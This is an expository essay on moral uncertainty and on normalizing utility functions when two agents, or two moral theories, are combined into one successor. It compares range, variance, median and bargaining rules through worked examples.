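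If the uncertainty is about facts, the problem has a solution. Suppose you care only about pleasure, defined as a certain kind of activity in the brain. You know the human would have 1 unit, and you think the two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2. Their expected total is 1.25, so you should favour the elephants. The argument for favouring the human averages the ratios of human to elephant pleasure, which is a mistake because it ignores how much you would gain or lose by switching.

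Under moral uncertainty, by contrast, there are two utility functions, and helping the human need not be worth 1 on both. If you multiply the brain-size view's numbers by 1,000, the expected value of helping the human is 500.5 and that of helping the elephants is 251. Tomasik concludes that this is the same problem as comparing utility between people.

It is easy to put moral theories on a common scale by accident. Someone who thinks that a chicken matters either two thirds or one tenth as much as a human, with equal probability, might take the average and say 0.38. But that assumes that a human matters equally on both views. If a chicken matters equally on both instead, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10 chickens, which averages to 5.75, so a chicken is worth only 0.17 of a human. You might prefer to hold the human fixed because you know human pain from the inside. This is a good reason if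 you are unsure what chickens feel, but if you are unsure what makes pain matter, it assumes an answer to the question you are trying to settle.

### Equal say

The principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, is meant to set a unit without favouring any theory. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a method that is neutral about which theory is correct. If you are very confident in any one theory, the method should not generally recommend actions that are very bad according to that theory. Matching average and total utilitarianism at one person fails this test, because someone nearly sure of average utilitarianism would still act as a total utilitarian in almost every choice about population. Matching them at 10¹⁰⁰ people also fails, because someone nearly sure of total utilitarianism would still act as an average utilitarian in almost every such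 choice.

The principle is too vague to produce a number until someone defines influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of the zero-one rule, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer equalizing variance.

They also consider the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. On this view, you might be "unfair" to Kantianism by believing it less than the arguments warrant, but not by letting it lose in a calculation. If a situation has low stakes according to some theory, we should represent it that way.

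The objection is good if there is a true comparison between the theories. Scaling a theory down because it would otherwise dominate your decisions is then like lowering your estimate of flood damage because floods were taking up too much of your insurance budget. If there is no true comparison, the objector has no way to say which representation is accurate. Average utilitarianism has low stakes when you match it with total utilitarianism at a population of one and huge stakes when you match it at 10¹⁰⁰, and neither version is a distortion of the other. We need some rule for choosing between them, and we can use equal say without assuming that theories can be wronged.

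### Doing without comparisons

James Hudson (1989) and Edward Gracely (1996) argued that comparisons between moral theories are never possible. John Broome, writing about climate change, thought they almost never are, because each theory values a change in population in its own units. If they are right, most sums of expected choice-worthiness are meaningless, and a person needs another way to decide.

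Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman argue that you should act on the theory in which you have the most credence. This rule, known as "my favourite theory", needs no common unit. If you have 60 percent credence in the theory that corresponds to A and 40 percent in the one that corresponds to B, you bring about P, however much anyone scales up B's numbers.

However, the rule depends on how you count theories. If the theory corresponding to A comes in two versions that differ only on something irrelevant to this choice, and you have 30 percent credence in each, then the theory corresponding to B becomes your favourite at 40 percent, and you bring about Q. The rule also ignores the stakes. You would choose an option that is slightly better on a theory in which you have 51 percent credence, even if it is enormously worse on a theory in which you have 49 percent.

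Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that an objection about stakes need not rely on the comparisons between theories that the rule was meant to avoid, because stakes also have a meaning within a single theory. A choice can matter far more than a typical choice according to one theory and far less according to another, and we can say so without a common unit.

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that you keep the formula but divide your credence among hypotheses about how valuable your options are, all in one unit, instead of among theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that there is no problem once you have such hypotheses, but asks how anyone could be justified in arriving at them. He describes a man who is unsure whether to eat fish because he can't decide between the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The man finds a manuscript in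 which Ross recommends maximizing one function and a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing another. Now he no longer has to think about theories, but he has no reason to believe that the two functions share a unit.

Aboodi thinks a woman whose own intuitions conflict is better placed. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible beside human concerns, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, because avoiding it would frustrate her. Then she assumes that animal suffering counts as much as human suffering. Her frustration is no worse, so avoiding the fish stays at −1, but eating it falls to −6. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, avoiding the fish is worth −1 and eating it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, so she doesn't eat it.

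This result depends on her frustration being equally bad on both hypotheses. If she multiplied her first set of numbers by more than 2.5, the formula would favor eating the fish. Aboodi claims that she may be entitled to rule this out, since she built both hypotheses herself and her evidence supports keeping the frustration constant. He thinks she would be just as entitled to rule it out if she called the hypotheses theories. Carr's proposal therefore seems to work in cases where a comparison between theories was already available.

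### Parliaments, bargains and budgets

Nick Bostrom and others suggested treating moral theories as if they had delegates in a parliament, who decide by some mixture of bargaining and voting. Tomasik prefers this to averaging. He imagines two factions in his brain, one that counts a chicken as two thirds of a human and another that counts it as one tenth, bargaining over how to divide his charitable resources. But nobody can work out what such a parliament would decide without rules for the bargaining and voting.

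Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and made the bargaining precise with a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. For each option, including gambles, you take each theory's gain over a disagreement point, raise it to the power of your credence in the theory, and multiply the results. You then choose the option with the largest product. No common unit is needed, because multiplying one theory's numbers by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor and so doesn't change the choice. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the choice either.

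In the running example, suppose the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score among the Pareto-optimal options, 0 for A and 2 for B. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule selects a gamble that yields P with 60 percent probability and Q otherwise. If R is the disagreement point instead, the probability of P rises to 75 percent. In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is whatever happens if the talks fail. Moral theories don't negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a point, and they find no choice uniquely compelling.

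One of their examples shows the attraction of the method and a problem with it. Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. According to total utilitarianism, killing the one person is slightly better, but where the money goes matters far more. Common-sense morality slightly favors helping the homeless but treats not killing as far more important. If Jenny chooses among the four combinations at once, the method has her let the two die and fund the extinction work, so each decision follows the theory that gives it more weight. But if she takes the decisions separately, the method has her toss a coin for each. Expected choice-worthiness gives the same answer either way, once the unit is fixed.

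Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the expected choice-worthiness rule. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), is more favourable to bargaining. It leaves open whether to choose bargaining or a version of the rule that sets each theory's unit by a structural feature, such as the theory's range or variance.

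Another approach is to give each theory a budget. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a version in which agents representing the theories receive shares of your resources in proportion to your credence and then bargain with one another. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining account that supports dividing donations in proportion to credence. They say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like this method, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. The Nash rule produces a proportional split in the simplest case, with two causes and no diminishing returns. But it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause as equally good, which is not what most people who want to split their donations have in mind.

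Splitting a budget by credence works well for donations because money is easy to divide. Keeping a promise in proportion to one's credence that promises matter is harder. A and B could also split the world 60–40 and each run its own part, but a merger is supposed to do better than such a treaty.

### Where theories differ from rivals

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats reaching an agreement between agents and being unsure between moral theories as the same problem. Both use the same formula and lack a common unit, but they differ in where the weights come from and what happens to the losing side.

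Credence in a moral theory differs from an agent's power. A good argument against a theory should lower your credence in it, but a good argument against B's goals does not weaken B's army. The objection to fanaticism is also different. It seems perverse to let a theory that you consider almost certainly false determine how you live. A successor that served a very weak B at A's expense would not be making that mistake, because B's goals are not a hypothesis that might be false. The objection is instead that A has no reason to build such a successor.

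If you choose P, you may be acting wrongly, but the theory that corresponds to B cannot start a war over it, as agent B might. Suppose fighting costs nothing and A would win with a probability of 60 percent. A would bring about P if it won, and B would bring about Q. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 to B, while a successor that chooses P is worth only 2. If B's numbers are ten times larger and the successor chooses Q, A gets 0 instead of the 6 it could expect from fighting. One side would reject the merger on either scale, so the choice of scale has to take the cost of war into account. Nothing corresponds to that cost when one person weighs two theories.

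Merging agents' objectives also differs from weighing theories because agents can lie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no normalization that leads to Pareto-optimal results is immune to lying, unless it lets one utility function dictate the outcome. In some situations, replacing a utility function in the sum with a different one leads to an outcome that the original function ranks higher. This is harmless to someone weighing theories, since nobody is submitting false theories to her. But it gives A and B a reason to misreport their preferences, or even to change them before the merger.

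Finally, the objection that nobody can be unfair to Kantianism doesn't apply when the loser is a person whose life goes worse, because a person can be wronged. If B is a program without feelings or interests, it may be no easier to wrong than a theory, but it could still refuse to merge without an equal say.

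## What if each agent's best and worst outcomes are set to one and zero?

The simplest candidate for a rule that gives both agents an equal say is the zero-one rule that Hausman discussed. It is also called range normalization, because the range of a set of numbers is the gap between the largest and the smallest:

normalized utility = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

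B's numbers are 2 for P, 10 for Q and 0 for R, so P gets (2 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.2. If B multiplies its numbers by ten, P gets 20/100, and if B adds 50 to them, P gets (52 − 50)/(60 − 50), both of which are still 0.2. Multiplying B's numbers by a positive constant or adding a constant to them no longer affects the result.

| Outcome | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| P′ | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
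| Q | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking options by this unweighted sum is called relative utilitarianism. Under this rule, the successor chooses P. It also chooses P with weights of 60 and 40, as it did on the original numbers, where both agents' scales already ran from 0 to 10.

Nascimento (2026) observes in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the usual normalizations all produce the same family of weighted sums. Making the weights equal is therefore a separate step.

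### Why the formula uses a difference

Dividing each agent's utilities by their total would give every agent the same amount of utility to spread over the outcomes, but the result would depend on each agent's zero point, which is arbitrary. A's numbers are 10, 10, 0 and 0, which add up to 20, so P would get 0.5 and Q would get 0. The numbers 20, 20, 10 and 10 describe the same preferences but add up to 60, which shrinks the gap between P and Q from a half to a sixth.

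Subtracting a constant can even reverse A's apparent preference. If we subtract 6 from each of A's original numbers, we get 4, 4, −6 and −6, which total −4. Dividing by −4 gives −1 for P and 1.5 for Q, so the successor would act as if A preferred Q. If we subtract 5 instead, the total is zero and we can't divide by it.

Range normalization avoids all this because adding a constant to an agent's utilities shifts the highest and lowest equally, so the range doesn't change. Subtracting the lowest utility in the numerator only sets the worst outcome to 0 and doesn't affect the successor's choices.

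### Deriving the rule from principles

Economists have looked for principles that lead to this formula and no other. The best-known result is in *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), which starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of those conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

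In the running example, that condition would leave the successor to choose between P and Q knowing only that A prefers P and B prefers Q. To find out that P is a poor outcome for B, and not a close second, we have to look at how B ranks P against R as well. Dhillon and Mertens therefore dropped the part of Arrow's condition that makes the group ignore how strong preferences are. They assumed roughly the following:

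- The members and the group all rank gambles by expected utility.
- It doesn't matter which member holds which preferences.
- Redundant outcomes don't matter. An outcome is redundant if everyone regards it as equal to the same gamble over other outcomes.
- If a member comes to favour an option, this doesn't count against the option.
- Small changes in preferences don't make the group's trade-offs jump, in a technical sense of continuity that the authors had to define with care.

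Relative utilitarianism, the range rule, is the only rule that meets the conditions. In the graph of A's and B's utilities, a redundant outcome lies on or inside the triangle formed by the others, so adding or removing it doesn't change the triangle. P′ is redundant because it lies at the same point as P. The range rule depends only on the triangle's width and height, so redundant outcomes don't affect it.

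Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation from similar conditions, and it is easier to see what each condition contributes. They imagine watching a planner choose on behalf of a group and ask at what rate the planner trades one member's chance of their best outcome against another's.

The argument starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the planner maximizes a weighted sum of zero-one utilities. So far, each member's weight can depend on everyone's preferences. The planner might give almost no weight to someone with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual. A separability condition rules out extra weight for being unusual by requiring that the rate at which the planner trades off two members' utilities depend only on those two members' preferences. It follows that each member's weight depends only on that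 member's own preferences.

The next condition removes the first possibility. Suppose you rank b between a and c, and nobody else cares which of the three happens. If you change your mind about where b lies between a and c, the planner's rates of exchange must stay the same. This condition is stronger than it looks, because by moving one outcome at a time we can turn almost any set of preferences into any other without changing your weight. Your weight is therefore the same whatever you want. If the planner also treats all members alike, the weights are equal.

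A stronger agent could reject that last condition and keep Börgers and Choo's others, which still lead to a sum of zero-one utilities with a fixed weight for each member. A and B need that form for a 60–40 merger. B has more reason to question the condition about b. It implies that the unit is the same for an agent that likes every outcome but one, an agent that dislikes every outcome but one, and an agent whose utilities are spread evenly between its best and worst outcomes. Someone who thinks an agent's say should depend on all of its preferences, including those in the middle, will not accept this.

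The theorem also needs at least three agents, so it doesn't cover a merger of two. The separability condition requires the rate between two agents to be independent of the others, which is an empty condition when there are no others. The proof requires more than six outcomes per agent. Börgers and Choo wanted to work out which choices would reveal a planner to be a relative utilitarian, and they don't argue that planners should meet their conditions.

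Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also point out that Dhillon and Mertens's result gives no formula when some members have identical or opposite preferences. Rivals may well have opposite preferences. Their zero-one utilities then sum to 1 for every outcome, so the successor is indifferent among all outcomes. If both agents come to like some middle outcome very slightly more, the successor will pursue only that outcome.

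### Results that cover two agents

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, need only two agents, more outcomes than agents, and a single set of preferences. They add one condition to Harsanyi's, which is that the group must be indifferent between two gambles if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the difference between the two gambles on the person's zero-one scale, or equivalently as a change in the person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst.

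Replacing Q for certain with a gamble that yields P with probability 5/6 and R otherwise raises A's utility from 0 to 5/6 and lowers B's from 1 to 5/6 × 0.2 = 1/6, a loss of 5/6. Since the gain equals the loss, the successor must be indifferent between Q and the gamble. P for certain is better than the gamble, so the successor prefers P to Q. With this extra condition, P must be worth 1.2 if R is worth 0 to the successor and Q is worth 1. Harsanyi's premises alone allowed any value above 0.2.

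B can accept Harsanyi's premises and still ask why five sixths of its range should count for as much as five sixths of A's. Karni and Weymark call treating these as equal a normative judgement, and admit that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. They offer some defences of the measure, for example that a difference in probability is a natural way to express how much someone wants something, but describe them all as contentious. They also don't claim that their theorem is a compelling argument for using the rule.

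The judgement does help them with an objection that Amartya Sen and Weymark himself had made to Harsanyi. Someone's choices among gambles don't show whether their well-being rises in line with their utility numbers or with the square root of those numbers, so a sum of the numbers may not be a sum of well-being. This isn't a problem for merging agents, because the successor is supposed to serve their preferences over gambles, which the numbers do describe.

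Two older derivations start from different judgements. In a 1998 paper, Edi Karni assumes that two people are equally well off if each has the same chance of their own best outcome and otherwise gets their own worst. An impartial observer must then be indifferent to two people swapping positions on this scale. These swaps require different people to face different gambles at the same time. A and B can't face different gambles, because a single successor will bring about one world for both of them.

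Uzi Segal's 2000 paper, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*, is about dividing a bundle of resources among people as the size of the bundle varies. It assumes that if one person takes everything, it makes no difference to society who that person is. On the zero-one scale, the dictator has 1 and everyone else has 0, so the total is the same whoever rules. But A as dictator would choose P, which gives B a fifth of its range, while B would choose Q, which gives A nothing. A would deny that these are equally bad, and the range rule also ranks P above Q. Segal's assumption fits only when a dictator leaves nothing for the others.

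### Moral theories and voters

Lockhart's version for moral theories is called the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, it treats all theories' most right actions as equally right, and does the same for their least right actions. The exception is a theory that rates all the available actions equally. Its range is zero, and we can't divide by zero, so Lockhart counts all the actions as maximally right on that theory. This doesn't affect the decision, because it adds the same amount to every option. Lockhart also resets the scale for each decision, using only the actions available at the time.

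Range voting applies the same arithmetic to elections, and the candidate with the highest total score wins. If all voters report their range-normalized utilities, the winner is the candidate that relative utilitarianism ranks highest. But nothing makes voters report their utilities honestly.

### Other rules treat everyone alike too

People often defend the range rule as fair because it applies one formula to everyone. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen called this argument "dubious", because other formulas do so as well. We could set each person's worst outcome to 0 and make their utilities for all the outcomes add up to 1. Because this rule subtracts the minimum first, it doesn't have the problem with negative totals. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli made a similar complaint about Lockhart's principle, asking why we should equalize the best and worst values and not, say,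 the best and the average. In the running example, the three rules give these totals at equal weights:

| Quantity made equal | A's numbers divided by | B's numbers divided by | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 10 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Sum of utilities above the worst (Sen) | 20 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gap between best and average (Sepielli) | 5 | 6.5 | 2.31 | 1.54 |

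Under Sen's alternative the successor brings about Q. Both agents can therefore call the rule that suits them symmetric.

Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant outcomes rules out Sen's alternative, which goes back to choosing P if the agents leave P′ off the list. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply differently in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They imagine a "top-heavy" theory, on which most options are good and a few are terrible, and a "bottom-heavy" theory, its mirror image. It seems an even-handed rule should give both theories the same scale.

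Suppose there are ten options, and the top-heavy theory rates nine of them at 1 and one at 0, for an average of 0.9. Its mirror image, the bottom-heavy theory, rates nine at 0 and one at 1, for an average of 0.1. Sepielli's alternative divides the top-heavy theory's numbers by 0.1 and the bottom-heavy theory's by 0.9, which makes the top-heavy theory nine times as influential. Sen's alternative does the reverse. Range normalization divides both by 1, so unlike these two rules it treats the mirror images alike. This symmetry isn't unique to range normalization, though, because measures of spread such as the variance also treat mirror images alike.

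### Two classes against a few extremes

The same authors have a more serious objection, which is that the range rule uses only the two ends of the scale. They contrast "bipolar" theories with "outlier" theories. A bipolar theory sorts the options into two classes and sees little difference within each class, such as the view that violating anyone's rights is impermissible and everything else is permissible. An outlier theory rates most options as roughly similar, with a few that are extremely good and a few that are extremely bad. If both theories are scaled to the same range, nearly every choice between a right act and a wrong one has stakes close to 1 for the bipolar theory, while most choices have tiny stakes for the outlier theory because its range is set by extremes that rarely come up.

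In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism. Value in the utilitarian theory ranges from a lower limit of ten billion lives of agony to an upper limit of ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

We can put numbers on this by assuming that a happy life counts as 1, a life of agony as −1, and that there are four people in the family. The utilitarian range is 20 billion, so on the zero-one scale, saving the family is worth 4/20,000,000,000, or two ten-billionths. Refusing to lie is worth 1 on the absolutist theory. After weighting by credence, the comparison is:

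- for lying: 0.99 × 0.0000000002, or about 0.0000000002
- for not lying: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Under the range rule, the case for not lying is about 50 million times stronger than the case for lying, so Sophie should let her family die. The lie would be justified only if it saved more than 200 million lives. Even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 percent, the rule would forbid lying to save four people. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this incredible and reject the rule because of it.

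They also give an argument for the rule, although they don't consider it the most natural version. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its numbers are from the nearest set of equal numbers. If that distance is the largest gap for any single option, the nearest such set lies midway between the theory's best and worst numbers. For B, that set is 5 everywhere, and the distance is 5, half of B's range. Theories then have equal influence when they have the same range. But this measure ignores every option except the best and worst, so anyone persuaded by Sophie's case will want a different one.

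The objection is weaker in at least one case where two agents merge. Suppose a utilitarian agent and an absolutist agent, whose goals are Sophie's two theories, merge with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Moving away from the utilitarian agent's best outcome can gain the absolutist agent at most 1, which adds at most 0.01 to the weighted total. So the successor never gives up more than 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, of the utilitarian agent's range. An agent that faced a 1 percent risk of losing its whole range in a war would accept a loss of about this size to avoid the war.

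The guarantee is useful only if the successor can bring about outcomes across that range. If it can affect only a few thousand lives, the guarantee is worthless, because 1/99 of the range is 200 million lives, more than are at stake. The absolutist agent then gets its way every time. So the utilitarian agent should accept the range rule only if the agents also agree to leave out remote possibilities when they set the scale.

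### Utility functions without limits

Some utility functions have no best or worst outcome. Karni and Weymark avoid the problem by assuming a finite number of outcomes, which guarantees a best and a worst one. If there is no best outcome but the utilities approach a limit, we can use the limit instead. For example, an AI whose utility from n paperclips is n/(n + 1) always wants more paperclips, but its utility approaches 1 without reaching it. Mathematicians call the gap between the upper and lower limits the function's oscillation, and here it is 1.

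An AI that values every additional paperclip equally is harder to deal with. If the scale stops at a trillion paperclips, a million more are worth a millionth of the range. If it stops at 10⁵⁰, they are worth 10⁻⁴⁴. As we raise the stopping point, every difference the AI cares about shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the AI has no influence on the merged objective. If the other agent values every thumbtack equally, the result depends on where we stop both scales. Stopping both at the same number makes one paperclip worth one thumbtack, but stopping the paperclip scale at twice that number makes a thumbtack worth two paperclips. Neither agent's preferences favour one choice over the other.

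Limiting the world's resources solves the problem for these two agents but not for every pair. The AIs with logarithmic utility, which divided the metal between them in the first section, have a best outcome if the amount of metal is finite. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an outcome without any paperclips is infinitely bad for the paperclip AI, and its range of utilities is infinite even in a finite world.

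A defender of the rule could answer that agents like these violate the conditions for having a utility function. If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, we can offer it a gamble with a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Continuity requires that some mixture of this gamble with a bad outcome be worse than a middling outcome, but any mixture that includes the gamble also has infinite expected utility. An agent that meets the conditions for all gambles must therefore have bounded utilities. An agent that only has to rank gambles with a finite number of outcomes, though, can meet them with unbounded utilities.

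Even if every agent's utility is bounded, the bounds may be extremely far away. An AI could value each paperclip equally up to 10⁵⁰ and be indifferent to any more. It would meet every condition and have a well-defined range, but under the range rule it would still lose nearly every dispute over a million paperclips to a rival that sorts outcomes into two classes.

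## What if each agent's utilities are given the same spread?

The range rule fixes an agent's unit from its best and worst outcomes and ignores everything in between. Other rules look at all the outcomes and ask how far apart an agent's utilities typically are. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* introduces three measures of this kind and compares them with the alternatives that Sepielli and Sen had mentioned. That makes five rules, each of which makes one quantity equal for all agents:

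- **Variance**: the average squared distance between an agent's utilities and their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same unit as the utilities, so the rule divides each agent's utilities by that.
- **Mean absolute difference**: the average gap between two outcomes picked at random.
- **Mean absolute deviation from the median**: the average gap between an outcome and the median, which is the middle value when the utilities stand in order.
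- **Max minus mean**: the gap between the best outcome and the average one (Sepielli's alternative).
- **Mean minus min**: the gap between the average outcome and the worst. This matches Sen's alternative as long as every agent's list has the same number of outcomes.

All five need a list of outcomes and a probability for each. Suppose P, P′, Q and R count equally. B's utilities are 2, 2, 10 and 0, with a mean of 3.5. Their distances from the mean are 1.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 3.5, the squares average 14.75, and the square root of that is 3.84. A's utilities are all 5 away from their mean of 5, so A's standard deviation is 5. At equal weights, the rules give these totals:

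| Quantity made equal | A | B | B's figure ÷ A's | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (variance) | 5 | 3.84 | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| Mean absolute difference | 6.67 | 5 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| Max minus mean | 5 | 6.5 | 1.30 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Mean minus min | 5 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
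| Range, for comparison | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Four of the five new rules choose Q, while max minus mean chooses P, as the range rule does. The fourth column shows why. In moving from P to Q, A loses 10 and B gains 8, so at equal weights the successor chooses Q whenever B's figure is less than 0.8 times A's. At weights of 60–40 in A's favor, B's figure must be less than 0.53 times A's, and only the median rule still chooses Q.

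B does well under the three measures of spread because A's utilities are as spread out as they can be. A sorts the outcomes into two classes, half at the top of its range and half at the bottom, which gives the largest standard deviation possible over that range. B has one outcome that stands out and three that are close together. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a rule to work this way because they think the range rule gives two-class theories too much power. In their diagrams, too, the median rule reduces the power of such theories the most.

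If B had the same utilities as A, but for different options (say, 10 for Q and R and 0 for P and P′), each measure would be the same for both agents and the rules would all agree. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with the three authors, calls this the one clear and easy case.

### A goal and its reverse

As the top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories showed, max minus mean and mean minus min give a goal and its reverse unequal influence. In a merger, this can decide the outcome. Suppose B's partner wants the exact opposite of what B wants. Subtracting B's utilities from 10 gives the partner 8 for P and P′, 0 for Q and 10 for R, with a mean of 6.5. Max minus mean then divides B's utilities by 6.5 and the partner's by 3.5.

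Every gain for one of these two agents is an equal loss for the other, so if they merged with equal weights, we would expect the successor to be indifferent. Under max minus mean, R gets 10/3.5 = 2.86 and Q gets 10/6.5 = 1.54, so the successor acts as if B did not exist. Under mean minus min, the totals are swapped and it serves B alone.

The three measures of spread avoid this, because reversing a goal doesn't change the size of any gap between two outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the two lopsided rules, since they see no reason to treat rare, extremely good outcomes differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

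### How rare the extremes must be

Whether the new rules do better than range in Sophie's case depends on how much probability they give to the extremes of her utilitarian theory, ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony.

Suppose that ordinary options are all worth roughly 0 on that theory, and that the two extremes together have a probability of q, split evenly. The theory's standard deviation is then 10¹⁰ × √q. Suppose also that the absolutist theory rates half of all options at 1 and half at 0. Its standard deviation is 0.5, the largest it could have, so this is the most favourable case for lying. After weighting by credence, the comparison is:

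- for lying: 0.99 × 4 / (10¹⁰ × √q)
- for not lying: 0.01 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.02

Variance normalization favors lying only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below 198 lives, which means q must be less than about 4 in 10¹⁶. If the extremes are more probable than that, variance normalization also requires Sophie to let her family die.

Under the other two measures of spread, lying wins at much higher values of q: below about one in 100 million for mean difference, and below about one in 50 million for the median rule. Variance is stricter because it squares distances, so an outcome ten billion lives from the mean contributes 10²⁰ before we multiply by its probability. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find that variance and mean difference give very similar results in the cases they draw, and that we can't choose between them by intuition. But for theories with remote extremes, the two rules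 can differ by a factor of thousands. All three rules do better in one respect than the range rule, under which the extremes would forbid the lie however improbable they were.

### Say as distance from indifference

To go beyond intuitions about cases, the paper defines equal say in two exact ways. The first, which also underlies its argument for the range rule, measures an agent's say by how far its utilities are from complete indifference. Every agent is imagined to start out indifferent, with the same amount of credit, and to use some of it for each move away from indifference. An agent can use all its credit on one outcome or spread it over several.

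To measure the distance, we treat an agent's utilities as the coordinates of a point. If P and Q were the only outcomes, A would be at (10, 0) and B at (2, 10), and an indifferent agent would be somewhere on the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. Four outcomes need four dimensions, but the calculation is the same. The indifferent point nearest to B has B's mean, 3.5, for every coordinate, and by Pythagoras' theorem its distance from B is

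√(1.5² + 1.5² + 6.5² + 3.5²) = √59 ≈ 7.68

The distance for A is 10. Both figures are twice the standard deviation. The paper equates the distance with the standard deviation, but the distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of outcomes, and that square root is 2 here. This factor is the same for every agent, so it is still true that agents are equally far from indifference exactly when they have the same variance. If we also shift each agent's utilities so that their mean is 0, we get z-scores, a standard way of comparing quantities that have no common unit.

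This argument assumes straight-line distance. We could instead add up the gaps for each outcome. The nearest indifferent point then has the agent's median for every coordinate, the distances are 20 for A and 10 for B, and equalizing them gives the median rule. Or we could count only the largest gap, which gives the range rule. All three distances belong to an infinite family. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord regard these three as the most natural, because the sum and the largest gap are the two ends of the family, and straight-line distance is the only member that treats all directions alike. They concede that this isn't enough to establish the variance rule.

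It is hard to see why A or B should care about directions. Treating all directions alike means that rotating the whole space leaves every distance unchanged. But a rotation mixes an agent's utility for P with its utility for Q, and the result doesn't correspond to anything the agents want or could trade. The argument does rule out max minus mean and mean minus min, because every distance in the family is the same for a goal and its reverse.

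### Say as the power to tip a decision

The other definition comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election, assuming that every combination of the other votes is equally likely. For theories, the counterpart of an extra vote is a small increase in credence. A theory's power is then the probability that such an increase would change which option wins, given great uncertainty about everything else in the sum. Making this probability equal for all theories gives the mean-difference rule.

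However, some decisions matter more than others. A utilitarian gains far more from deciding whether a million people die than from deciding whether someone is pricked with a pin. So it seems better to equalize the expected gain, which is the probability of tipping a decision multiplied by how much better the new winner is according to the theory. Measuring that gain requires a unit, which is what normalization is supposed to provide. The solution here is to require that the same normalization be used to add up the theories and to measure the gains. Variance normalization is provably the only one that then gives every theory the same expected gain.

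The theorem covers decisions with a finite number of options, drawn from a list that may be infinite but must be countable. It assumes the following about the probabilities of facing different decisions and of different totals for the options:

- No option is special in advance. Swapping the labels on the options would not change the probabilities of their totals.
- The probabilities are spread smoothly over the possible totals, without gaps.
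- Whether an option is available in a decision is independent of which other options are available.
- A technical bound ensures that the average chance of tipping a decision, per unit of added credence, is finite.

The proof compares two options, X and Y. Suppose Y is ahead of X by g before we add the theory, and the theory prefers X by d. If we give the theory a small credence p, X overtakes Y only if g is smaller than about p × d. Because the probabilities are smooth, the chance that g is that small is proportional to p × d. Because no option is special, the constant of proportionality is the same for every pair in decisions with the same number of options. Three options could also be nearly tied, but the probability of this is proportional to p², so we can ignore it when p is tiny.

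The chance that the theory changes the winner is therefore proportional to the sum of the gaps d over all pairs of options, and so to the mean absolute difference. When the winner changes, the theory gains d, so the expected gain is proportional to the sum of the squared gaps. The average squared gap between two options picked at random, with repeats allowed, is always twice the variance. For example, B's gaps for the six pairs of outcomes are 0, 8, 2, 8, 2 and 10, and their squares add up to 236. Each pair comes up twice among the 16 ordered picks, so the average is 472/16 = 29.5, twice B's variance of 14.75.

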